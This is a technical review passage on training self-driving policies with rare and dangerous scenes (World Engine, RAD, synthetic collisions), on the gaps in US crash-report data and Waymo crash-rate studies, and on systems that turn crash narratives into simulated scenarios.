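The closed-loop test consists of 288 rare four-second scenes from recordings the policy had not trained on. The policy succeeds if it neither collides nor leaves the road. Rule-based drivers control the other vehicles, keeping to their lanes and adjusting their speed to the traffic ahead. The table below gives *World Engine*'s main results, with progress measured relative to the human driver. The last column is an open-loop score on recorded images of the rare scenes.

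| Further training | Success | Progress | Closed-loop PDM Score | Open-loop PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 | 47.14 |
| Imitation on rare logs | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 | 52.55 |
| Reward, common logs | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 | 49.36 |
| Reward, rare logs | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 | 59.20 |
| Reward, rare synthetic replays | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 | 62.69 |
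| Reward, rare simulated driving, no diffusion traffic | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 | 61.88 |
| Full World Engine | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 | 59.83 |

The policy trained on synthetic replays was almost as successful as the full method, but its progress fell from 46.71 to 32.49. This suggests that it often got through the four seconds by braking whenever anything seemed wrong. On ordinary scenes, its open-loop score also fell, from 85.64 to 82.61, while the full method's rose to 88.95.

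The full method crashed much less than the base policy and made about as much progress. That is a better tradeoff, but the improved policy may have driven somewhat more slowly in the scenes it completed without crashing. A simulated drive ends at the first collision, so if progress counts only the distance before it, a policy that crashes less should cover more ground at the same speed. Adding the diffusion traffic also seems to have slowed the policy, since it raised success from 77.96% to 88.89% but reduced progress from 56.74 to 47.66.

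Reward training on real recordings of rare scenes raised the open-loop score by 12 points, about as much as the full method did, but surprisingly did not change the closed-loop success rate. Training the policy on the consequences of its own driving may teach it something that scoring plans against a recording does not. Another possible explanation is that the full method benefited from training in the same simulator used for the test, with the same kind of rendered images. The full method also improved open-loop scores, which use recorded images, so its policy learned more than the look of the simulator. However, that improvement does not show how much of the extra closed-loop gain would carry over to real streets.

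### Sampling error

With 288 scenes, a success rate of 74% has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 288), or about 2.6 percentage points. Treating each policy's run as independent gives these errors for the differences:

| Comparison | Difference in success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Common logs against base policy | −4.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Rare logs against common logs | +3.7 points | 3.8 points |
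| Full method against base policy | +15.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Full method against synthetic replays | +1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Full method with and without diffusion traffic | +10.9 points | 3.1 points |

A difference usually needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The full method's gain is well above that threshold. The 4-point drop after training on common logs is below it, although *World Engine* treats the drop as evidence that ordinary recordings fail to address rare scenes and may even do harm. The table also does not establish that rare logs beat common ones in closed loop, but they do in the open-loop test, where the gap of almost 10 points is too large to be explained by the choice of 288 scenes.

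Every policy faced the same scenes, so the runs are not really independent, and the comparison depends on how many scenes changed from success to failure and how many changed the other way. A 4-point drop is a net loss of about 12 scenes. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 14 scenes got worse and 2 got better, but quite a good one if 30 got worse and 18 got better. The published table omits these counts, and several of its success rates do not correspond to whole numbers of scenes out of 288, for no stated reason.

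Even with this problem, the large gain would be very hard to get by luck. The base policy failed in about 76 scenes and the full method in 32. In the worst case, these were entirely different scenes, so the full method did better in 76 and worse in 32. Neither calculation accounts for randomness in training. Lu and colleagues trained each policy three times and found that failure rates sometimes varied by about a percentage point between runs, but *World Engine* gives only one figure per method.

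### How the researchers chose the test scenes

*World Engine* describes its test scenes as those "where baseline models are most likely to fail". OpenDriveLab (2026), the Hong Kong laboratory that released the data, stores them in a folder called "navtest_failures". Choosing scenes this way can make a new policy appear better than the baseline when it isn't. Suppose two equally good policies each fail in a random 10% of scenes, independently of each other. If both are tested only on the scenes where the first failed, the first scores zero and the second scores about 90%.

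The closed-loop result cannot be an extreme case of this selection effect, since the base policy passed 74% of the scenes. If the scenes were selected for its failures, those failures came from some other test, probably an open-loop one, where it scores 47 on these scenes and 86 on common ones. The other rows of the results provide a further check. If the base policy was unlucky on the selected scenes, any policy that differs from it should do better on them, yet further training on common logs did not raise the success rate, and imitation on rare logs raised it by less than a point. This check is imperfect because policies that changed more would gain more, but selection probably accounts for only a small part of the 15 points.

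The 15-point gain applies only to the rare scenes, which make up 2.4% of the 12,146 scenes in the test collection. If success on the other scenes stayed the same, the gain over the whole collection would be about 0.36 points. A passenger would not notice this on most journeys, but it might still be the most valuable gain of its size available, because the rare scenes are the ones with crashes in them.

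### How much ordinary data would do the same?

The study also trained base policies on different amounts of ordinary driving, from about 12,000 to 103,000 scenes. Scores on common scenes kept improving with more data, while scores on rare ones began to level off. The full method, starting from the policy trained on about 50,000 scenes, beat the policy trained on all 103,000. This direct comparison supports the claim that, at least in this simulator, training on dangerous scenes helps more than putting the same effort into more routine driving.

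The larger claim comes from extending a curve well beyond the largest training set that anyone tried. According to the paper's text, ordinary data would have to increase about tenfold to match the closed-loop gain, and OpenDriveLab repeats that figure. A caption in the same paper and the project page by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the increase as about 14 times.

The estimate of 14 times as much data is very rough. If that much data gives 15.2 points, each doubling gives about 4 points. But if the curve is a straight line through four measurements, each with the standard error of 2.6 points from the 288-scene test, the true gain per doubling could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 6 points, and the equivalent amount of data between about 6 and 200 times. Testing every policy on the same scenes would narrow that range somewhat. If the curve levels off, the equivalent amount of data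 would be larger. The difference between 10 and 14 times is small compared with the effect of either measurement error or levelling off.

### Huawei's simulations and the road test

The team then applied the method to Huawei's Advanced Driving System, a driver-assistance product installed in more than a million vehicles. Its base policy had trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. Further training mixed one million clips from World Engine with five million clips of common driving. The simulated tests ran on the cars' onboard computer and lasted about 20 seconds per scenario.

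| Scenarios | Event | Change after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | cut-in collisions | −45.5% |
| 643 rare cut-ins | time-to-collision events | −13.4% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| 10,986 common scenarios | collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
| 10,986 common scenarios | collisions with static objects | −20.0% |

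All six changes are improvements, including those in ordinary traffic, which is encouraging for a policy that started out much stronger than the academic one. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of collisions, which the percentages don't show. A 45.5% reduction could easily be luck if collisions fell from 11 to 6, but almost certainly isn't if they fell from 110 to 60. The smaller improvement for pedestrians and cyclists is at least consistent with the team's acknowledgement that the diffusion model reproduces their behaviour less faithfully.

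There is also no sign of the control that made the nuPlan experiment useful, which here would be a policy trained for just as long without the World Engine clips. The improved policy received a good deal of extra training, most of it on common driving. The results therefore show that the combined changes helped, but not whether, or how much, the dangerous scenes contributed.

On the road, the improved policy drove about 200 km in and around Shanghai without anyone having to take over. It drove a 65 km route of mainly urban motorways twice by day and a 70 km route through town once at night. The base policy needed one intervention, when another car began to merge into its lane, the policy tried to accelerate, and the other driver had to abandon the manoeuvre. In a similar situation, the improved policy adjusted its speed early.

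One intervention against none is very weak evidence that the new policy is safer. If the two policies were equally good and drove the same distance, a single intervention would happen under the base policy half the time. Zero interventions in 200 km is also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as one every 67 km. If the base policy really needed an intervention every 200 km and the new one half as often, showing that difference reliably would take about 9,000 km of driving with each. The test does show that a policy trained partly on rendered images can control a real car through city traffic, which was not guaranteed.

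*World Engine* names several other limits. The method can only find kinds of failure that already appear in the recordings. The rendered images get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from the recorded path, and a policy needs those off-path images to learn to swerve. The hand-written reward may miss finer points of good driving. Repeating the whole cycle for several rounds of further training made the small academic policy unstable. The team suspects that the policy lacked the capacity to learn new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned.

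### Separating dangerous scenes from the reward

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, had already combined 3D Gaussian splatting with reinforcement learning. The researchers selected 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. The other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, unlike those in World Engine. The reward penalised collisions and large departures from the human driver's path. Training alternated four steps of reinforcement learning with one step of imitation learning.

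The resulting policy collided in 8.9% of the 337 test clips, compared with 22.9% for a version trained only by imitation and 27.0% for VADv2, an earlier imitation-based policy. That is about 30 collisions, against 77 for the imitation-only version, a difference well beyond sampling error. The exact size of the improvement is less certain, because the study appears to have chosen the four-to-one ratio using the same test clips. The neighbouring ratios gave collision rates of 13.7% and 12.5%, so the 8.9% may be partly due to chance.

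RAD did not test reinforcement learning on ordinary clips, so its results don't show how much the risky clips contributed. They do show that the risky clips were not enough by themselves. When the researchers removed the penalty for hitting moving objects but kept the same training clips and the other penalties, the policy collided in 23.8% of tests, no better than imitation alone. As with the synthetic collisions in ChauffeurNet, the policy needed a training signal that marked these collisions as bad.

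*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, uses one network to propose plans and another, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, to rank them. To save computation, it shifts the policy's internal map of the scene as the car moves instead of rendering new camera images. In another comparison of complete systems, the study reports 56% fewer collisions than with strong diffusion-based planners.

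*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two factors. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, had no real crash data, so they made their own. A language model turned written descriptions of collisions into rough positions, speeds and manoeuvres, and a second model turned those into traffic on a real map. A filter kept crashes in which the vehicles stayed in their lanes and at least one plan from a fixed list would have avoided contact. Of 53,510 attempts, 1,902 passed the filter. When the team used text from crash reports instead of descriptions written for the purpose, only 517 passed.

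The policy saw object positions and a map, and learned to predict the simulated score of every plan on the list. This avoids the usual difficulty that a crash supplies no good action to imitate. On 200 synthetic crashes held back for testing, the study compared three versions:

| Training | PDM Score on synthetic crashes | No at-fault collision | PDM Score on ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and simulated scores | 0.266 | 0.480 | 0.831 |
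| Simulated scores only | 0.336 | 0.530 | 0.833 |
| Simulated scores only, with crash scenes | 0.415 | 0.625 | 0.832 |

The advertised 56% improvement compares the first row with the last. Nearly half of it came from dropping imitation, before the policy was trained on any crash scenes. Adding crash scenes then contributed 0.079, while performance in ordinary driving stayed the same. Their effect on collisions is only just distinguishable from chance. With 200 tests, the rise from 0.530 to 0.625 is a little under two standard errors, treating the runs as independent and each test as pass or fail. The best policy still failed in more than a third of the scenes, although all of them had a known solution. Because the test crashes came from the same generator as the training crashes, the policy may have learned patterns specific to that generator as well as how to avoid collisions.

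The study also tested the policies on real recordings, which the researchers had picked because the first policy had hit something or come too close to another vehicle in them. The score rose from 0.264 to 0.400, but nearly any different policy would have looked better on these scenes, because picking them this way put the first policy's time-to-collision score close to zero (0.007). The selection problem is much more direct here than in World Engine.

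Which scenes are dangerous may also depend on the driving policy. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a way to construct 50 scenes that exploit a given planner's weaknesses, each with a safe way out for the planner to learn. In a closed-loop test, training each planner on the scenes made for it cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. When DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. A shared library of dangerous scenes might therefore help any one policy much less than the same number of scenes chosen for it.

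## What crash reports and near-miss recordings contain and omit

Few of the dangerous scenes in these experiments came from records of real crashes. The NVIDIA team got far fewer usable scenes from crash reports than from descriptions written for the purpose. Part of the difficulty is that people made the crash records for insurers, courts and regulators.

### The main sources

| Source | Who produces it | Usual contents | Main gaps |
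|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated crash files | specialists who examine the vehicles and the scene | narrative, diagram, sometimes reconstructed speeds | minor crashes, near misses |
| Police reports | an officer who arrived afterwards | coded fields, narrative, often a diagram | timing, crashes nobody reported |
| Federal reports on automated vehicles | the maker or operator of the vehicle | coded fields, speed before the crash, narrative | video, changes in speed, mileage |
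| Naturalistic driving studies | instruments in volunteers' cars | continuous video and speed | severe crashes |
| Online dashcam collections | whoever posted the video | video from inside the car | measured speeds and distances, ordinary driving |

In the United States, the most detailed files come from NHTSA's own investigations, including its Crash Injury Research and Engineering Network (CIREN), which studies crashes with seriously injured occupants. *CrashAgent* (2025) describes a system that rebuilds crashes in simulation using the written description and scene diagram from NHTSA files. Some in-depth databases also give each road user's path over roughly the last five seconds before impact, according to Olleja's 2024 thesis, *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Chalmers University of Technology, Sweden). These paths are reconstructed using several assumptions,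 so their timing could easily be off by the quarter of a second that decided the outcome in the braking example.

Police reports cover far more crashes, but in less detail. According to *Large Language Models in Analyzing Crash Narratives* (2023), most police narratives contain enough information to determine the manner of collision, such as rear-end or head-on. That is enough for road statistics, but training a driving policy also requires distances and timings.

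Naturalistic studies do record those things, because the cameras run all the time, but they capture few crashes and hardly any severe ones. A presentation on loss of control by NHTSA (2026) used a sample of police reports with 19,641 such vehicles, representing about 2.7 million nationwide. SHRP 2, a large American naturalistic study, supplied 232 loss-of-control events, including near-crashes.

Dashcam collections offer video of many more crashes. Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025), in *SAVeD*, searched over 300,000 social media videos for phrases such as "self-driving vehicle near miss" and kept 2,119. The videos, all filmed from inside cars with driver assistance, show 1,040 crashes, 602 near misses, and 477 system errors that a human driver corrected by taking over. Annotators marked the frame of each crash and the moment evasive action began, timing that written reports lack.

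The videos don't come with measurements from the car. Zhai and colleagues use software to estimate distance from a single camera, then use that to estimate time to collision. They often had to use the driver's hands, the subtitles or the car's model and year to infer whether driver assistance was on. They define a near miss as an event in which the car took evasive action, without a numerical threshold. The collection also reflects what people choose to post. It has almost twice as many crashes as near misses, although near misses are far more common on the road.

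### What companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires the companies it names to report crashes involving driving automation. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on June 16, and requires reporting for three years from the date of issue. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least under certain conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash must be reported only if the system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before it, so some reports describe crashes that happened after a human had taken over.

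| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | report within five days | report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | report within five days | no report |
| Other crash with damage above $1,000 | monthly report | no report |
| Damage up to $1,000, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | monthly report | no report |
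| Damage up to $1,000 in any other crash | no report | no report |

The last row mainly removes minor crashes in which someone else hit a stationary automated vehicle. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026) kept these terms on the grounds that reports of minor collisions are less likely to help the agency find defects. Because of the exemption, automated vehicles will appear to hit others in a larger share of their crashes from June 2025 onwards, even if they drive as before.

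In the same notice, NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports, mileage figures or outside verification, mostly because of the extra work for companies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so these terms may change.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Companies bracket the words in the narrative that they consider confidential, and the public file leaves them out. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some had no text left. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) questioned the removal of road names, which other crash databases publish.

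Redaction has hidden most of what companies wrote about crashes involving driver assistance. In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) discarded federal reports with redacted or missing narratives before giving the rest to a language model. They kept 1,764 of 1,790 reports on automated driving systems, but only 352 of 2,582 on driver assistance. A policy trained on the public narratives will therefore learn mostly from reports about robotaxis, especially Waymo's.

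### Missing crashes, missing facts and missing miles

Drivers often don't report minor crashes, and they don't report some serious ones. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. When a car using driver assistance crashes, the manufacturer may learn of it only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that accompanies the data, warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them.

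Each company writes the narrative of its own vehicle's crash. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's. Companies have a reason to be careful about what they include, though this doesn't make the narratives false. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared narratives with the coded fields of the same reports. Of 112 reports that recorded an airbag deployment, at least 20 had a narrative that left it out. Narratives also left out police involvement in at least 237 of the 512 reports that recorded it, and injuries in at least 18 of the 241 that recorded any.

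The coded fields can also mislead. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. A tow is a poor sign of a severe crash because operators tow a robotaxi whenever it cannot resume driving itself, for instance after a knock to a sensor. Companies also fill in the operator-type field differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none", while Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since stopped operating, entered a remote operator. Filtering for "none" in the years 2021–2024 gives 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's.

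Duplicate reports are also common. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, partly because Waymo and the contractor that supplied its test drivers had both reported the same crashes. Training on the raw file would give some crashes two or three times the weight of others for no reason related to safety.

Federal reports also lack the mileage needed to turn crash counts into rates. Companies testing in California must report their miles to the state. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of incidents in California stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024 while the number per mile fell. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues say in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that, among companies with deployed fleets, only Waymo has published mileage in a form that researchers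 can combine with the federal reports. They work for Waymo, but the IIHS researchers ran into the same limit.

A policy that learned only from crash reports would have a similar problem. The automated vehicle was stopped in 429 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, which makes stopping look more dangerous than moving. The reports omit the many times a car stopped and was not hit, so the training data must also include ordinary driving.

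### Two readings of the same reports

Training on a crash report usually requires some judgement about what went wrong. Two studies of the federal reports disagree sharply about how often the automated vehicle was at fault.

| | Silva and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,168 reports, 2021–2025 | 736 crashes, July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Vehicles | 1,764 automated driving systems, 352 driver assistance, 52 other | vehicles able to drive without a human (Level 4) |
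| Duplicates | no merging described | merged |
| Left out | redacted or missing narratives | private property, events that were not crashes, manual driving, two missing narratives |
| Judge | a language model | three researchers, with agreement between at least two |
| Question | What was the primary cause, and which part of the system failed? | Was the automated vehicle the primary contributor? |
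| Answer | perception or planning failed in 64% | yes in 7%, maybe in 3% |

The difference in vehicles explains little of the gap. Even if all 404 reports on driver assistance and other systems were attributed to perception or planning, 990 of the 1,764 reports on automated driving systems, or 56%, would be too. The exclusions don't explain it either. Even if the automated vehicle was the primary contributor in all 239 incidents that Teoh and colleagues removed, their combined figure for "yes" and "maybe" would rise only from 10% to about 32%. Duplicates and the additional reports from 2025 could account for some of the rest, but hardly all of it.

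The instructions to the language model probably matter more. Silva and colleagues instructed their system, CRASH, to count the automated vehicle as having failed if it was moving and its action contributed to the crash, or if it was late to detect something or react. A robotaxi that slows for a pedestrian and gets hit from behind could meet the first condition because it was moving and its braking contributed, even though most people would call the driver behind the main cause.

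The reports also seldom record when the hazard became visible and when the vehicle detected it, and both are needed to conclude that the vehicle perceived the hazard late. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that narratives often omit timing and sensor behaviour, yet their system found a late response in 57% of all reports.

They had five researchers from their own group mark the system's answers on 50 cases as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. An answer counted as correct if at least one reviewer accepted it. By that lenient standard, the system was right about the vehicle's responsibility in 86% of cases and the primary cause in 76%, but about the part that failed in only 46%. The 64% figure depends on its answers about the failed part. The reviewers agreed with each other only 53–67% of the time, depending on the question, and found too little information to judge the failed part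 in up to 68% of cases. They might also have accepted some answers that they would not have reached on their own.

The IIHS researchers also relied on narratives, and the companies that wrote them may have influenced the researchers' judgement. Jang found this effect in a different language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it was told to judge which vehicle struck the other purely from the points of contact. The coded damage fields identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other, and the model agreed on only 7. When the model judged whether a crash was serious enough to report to the police, changing only the operator's name altered its judgement in 14% of test cases. So one language model seems to blame the automated vehicle too often and another too rarely, and careful human readers may also blame it too rarely to some extent.

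The fields that record where each vehicle was damaged are harder to slant, and they support the IIHS reading. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, Jang found that driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. NHTSA's analysts reached a similar result for other kinds of crash. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) reports that the other vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of 303 same-direction sideswipes and 95% of 201 backing crashes.

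Judging a vehicle's driving by such ratios assumes that how often others hit it depends only on how much it drives. Scanlon and colleagues consider that assumption unsuitable for automated vehicles, whose driving style may affect how often others hit them. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash without hitting anyone. Teoh and colleagues allowed for this by judging that, among the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was the striking one in about 6% and the likely primary contributor in 13%. Even so, the evidence strongly suggests that other people caused most of these crashes.

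### What a wrong blame label would teach a policy

Suppose a robotaxi stops at a red light, the car behind runs into it, and the report is mislabeled "late perception". A training method that treats the recorded action as one to avoid will make stopping at that light less likely. Many such labels could teach a policy to roll through red lights or to brake later when another car is close behind. The opposite mistake is less dramatic but also harmful, because if the robotaxi had braked for a shadow and the crash were labeled as the other driver's fault, training would do nothing to discourage braking for shadows.

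The two studies give a rough idea of how many labels might be wrong. If automated vehicles were the main cause of about 10% of their crashes, and the language model attributed at least 56% to perception or planning, then at least four in five of those labels are wrong. Averaging over more reports would not help, because nearly all the errors overstate the automated vehicle's role.

For training, it may be more useful to label whether a different action would have avoided the crash than to label who was to blame. A car that enters a junction on green and is hit by someone running the red light is not at fault, but an alert driver might have seen the other car coming and braked. Neither study recorded avoidability for every crash, although the instructions to CRASH made an exception for avoidable rear-end collisions. Determining it usually requires reconstructing the crash with speeds and distances.

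### Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study

The IIHS study was mainly meant to compare crash rates, so the researchers had to separate trivial contacts from real crashes. For each narrative, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" for 80 of the 736 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22%.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on comparable roads, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

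This result depends heavily on where one draws the line between a trivial contact and a crash:

| Waymo driverless events counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to the police | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |
| Reportable or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row is unfair because it compares scratches on robotaxis with crashes serious enough for a police report. Anyone who divided the federal counts by Waymo's mileage and looked up the police figures would make the same comparison. Teoh and colleagues used the middle row as the cautious choice. Records of police involvement provide a partial check on their judgement. The federal reports noted it in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest.

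Some of the difference may come from where and how the cars drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the study had no mileage data by speed limit to correct for this. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but about half of its cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. The results also apply only to Waymo, which by then had far more driverless miles than in the early years of the data.

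Fewer driverless crashes also means fewer crash reports to learn from, and the mix of crash types differs from that of human drivers. Jang found that turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. A language model assigned the crash types, and the result for turns is less certain than the one for single-vehicle crashes because the coded fields cannot confirm it in every version of the analysis. A new driving policy might still handle these situations badly, and its developers would find more examples of them in police reports on human drivers.

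### Whether near misses resemble crashes

Olleja tested one way to use near misses in place of crashes. He took near-crashes and everyday driving, replaced the driver with a model that does not respond to danger, and ran the simulation until the vehicles collided. He then compared these artificial crashes with reconstructions of real ones, and applied automated emergency braking to both.

The artificial crashes were very different from the real ones. They were less severe, and the situations leading up to them were less critical. The thesis therefore advises against using near-crashes or everyday driving to generate crashes for this kind of safety assessment. An emergency braking system tested on such crashes would probably face easier problems than on the road.

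The artificial crashes were probably milder because the encounters they were based on were milder to begin with, even though an unresponsive driver ought to make a crash worse. Much everyday driving consists of following another car at nearly the same speed. A driver at 15 m/s who fails to notice that the car ahead has slowed to 12 m/s will hit it at a relative speed of only 3 m/s.

Near misses also exclude the worst encounters by definition. If a car is approaching too fast for braking to prevent a crash and the driver can't swerve, the encounter will appear only in crash records. Some near misses, however, would have ended harmlessly even without braking, as in the cut-in study by Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman.

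Other researchers have been more willing to use near misses as substitutes for crashes. Olleja lists several, among them Hydén in 1987, Guo and colleagues in 2010, and Laureshyn and Várhelyi in 2018. Two earlier studies, by Davis and colleagues in 2011 and Bärgman and colleagues in 2015, generated crashes from near-crashes much as Olleja did. Jonas Bärgman later supervised Olleja's thesis and co-wrote the comparison that argues against the practice.

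Zhai and colleagues argue for near misses on different grounds. They say that crash reports cannot show a system nearly failing and then recovering, and that these moments reveal its limits. They did not test whether the encounters in their near-miss videos resemble those in their crash videos, though a collection with both would be a reasonable place to test this.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers use near misses for different purposes. A count of near misses can help to rank junctions by danger, even if the crashes there happen at higher speeds, as long as junctions with more near misses also have more crashes. Using near misses to generate crashes is more demanding, because the speeds and types of encounter have to match those in crashes. Among these studies, only Olleja's compares the two directly. He also used near-crashes in the cut-in study,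 where they suited the purpose because they record real people reacting to danger.

Olleja's advice is about assessing safety systems. Training a policy is different because even a mild encounter can help it learn the safety limit. But a training set made up only of near misses would contain few high-speed approaches to stopped or slow vehicles, where the driver has to act long before the situation looks urgent. Those cases would have to come from crash records or deliberately constructed scenes.

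## Turning written crash reports into simulated scenarios

To train a driving policy on a written crash report, engineers must first turn the report into a scene that runs in a simulator. They used to do this by hand, but several recent systems use language models for much of the work. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) rebuilds fatal crashes on maps of the roads where they happened. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) works from NHTSA investigation files, and *CrashAgent* does the same with a larger NHTSA collection. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses the reports that companies must file about automated vehicles.

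### From a narrative to a running scene

Safa and colleagues reproduce the full narrative of one crash, case 128697 in NHTSA's CIREN files. On a cloudy day, a Volkswagen New Beetle (V1) was heading west on a dry two-lane road and a Chevrolet Monte Carlo (V2) was heading east. The driver of V2 "reportedly fell asleep", and her car drifted left across the centreline. The fronts of the two cars collided off-centre. V1 spun about 170° anticlockwise and stopped beyond the road's north edge, facing east-southeast. V2 turned about 40° anticlockwise and stopped in the westbound lane, facing north-northeast. A helicopter took V1's driver to a trauma centre. The narrative doesn't include any speeds before the crash, distances or times.

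The conversion begins with a language model, GPT-4o mini, which reads the narrative, the diagram and the relevant traffic rules, and fills in a form with a fixed set of entries. For this crash, the entries include cloudy weather, daytime, and a straight road with two directions of traffic and a broken line. The form also records each vehicle's type, manoeuvre and position relative to something else in the scene, and which traffic rule someone broke. The model then compares its answers with the sources and corrects any that disagree. Filling in a form gives the model less room to invent details than writing the simulator's code directly would.

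These models read diagrams less reliably than text, often miscounting lanes and misplacing vehicles. *CrashAgent* therefore cuts the diagram into pieces, has the model look at one road or one vehicle at a time, and combines the answers. When the answers conflict, conclusions about roads override conclusions about lanes.

The next step is to choose or build the road. Safa and colleagues use four templates (straight, curve, crossroads and T-junction) and ready-made maps from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so case 128697 takes place on a two-lane road in one of CARLA's invented towns. CrashAgent builds a new road from parts, choosing the number of lanes, the branches and the curvature. TRACE looks up the crash's coordinates and downloads the real road network from OpenStreetMap, a free public map. Converting this network for CARLA flattens the land, which rules out bridges and tunnels.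 TRACE also has to merge the separate lanes into one wide road, because CARLA otherwise stops cars from crossing solid lines or driving against the traffic.

The vehicles then need speeds and paths, and here each system fills the gaps differently:

- Safa and colleagues' system uses 10 m/s (36 km/h) when it has no speed, and varies this between 8 and 12 m/s. It writes the scene in Scenic, a programming language that accepts a range in place of a fixed number.
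- TRACE starts from federal records of fatal crashes, which have 1,000 to 1,500 coded fields and may include speeds. A language model works backwards from the collision to guess where each vehicle started. A program checks that the starting points lie on the road and that the vehicles face the right way, and asks the model again if they don't.
- CrashAgent uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of numbers and keeps recombining the best ones. A set scores well if the vehicles that collided come close together, the others stay apart, and events happen in the reported order.
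- In Parashar and Fan's system, a language model picks the speeds and gaps itself. The other car can drive normally, brake suddenly, or accelerate and then brake.

The simulator runs the scene, and the system or a person checks the result. TRACE accepts a reconstruction if the crash happens within 5 m of the reported place, each vehicle turns or goes straight as reported, and the points of impact roughly match the report. The records give impact points as clock positions, with 12 at the front of the car, and TRACE allows an error of two hours either way, so a reported frontal impact can be anywhere from 10 to 2 o'clock in the simulation. None of these checks covers speed or timing.

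The last step is to change the simulated scene. Safa and colleagues generate 2,000 random versions of each scene, but these vary several things at once, so they do not isolate the effect of any one change. CrashAgent comes closer to a true counterfactual. It describes behaviour as pairs of a trigger and an action, such as braking when another car gets within a certain distance. A language model labels one pair as faulty, and the system adjusts that pair until the crash no longer happens. This shows that the behaviour contributed to the simulated crash, but the CrashAgent team acknowledges that changing the other driver's behaviour could also have prevented it. In case 128697, the crash might have been avoided if V2's driver had woken up or if V1's driver had swerved sooner, but only the first is relevant to blame.

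### What the success rates measure

| Study | Reports | Result | Driving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salsabil and Elbaum | 100 sampled | 52 crashes reproduced | none trained or tested |
| Safa and colleagues | 100 sampled from 2,538, of which 50 checked | 99% accuracy in filling in the form | Autoware tested, none trained |
| *CrashAgent* | 150 sampled from 32,640, of which 50 used to test full scenes | a collision in 92% of scenes | none trained or tested |
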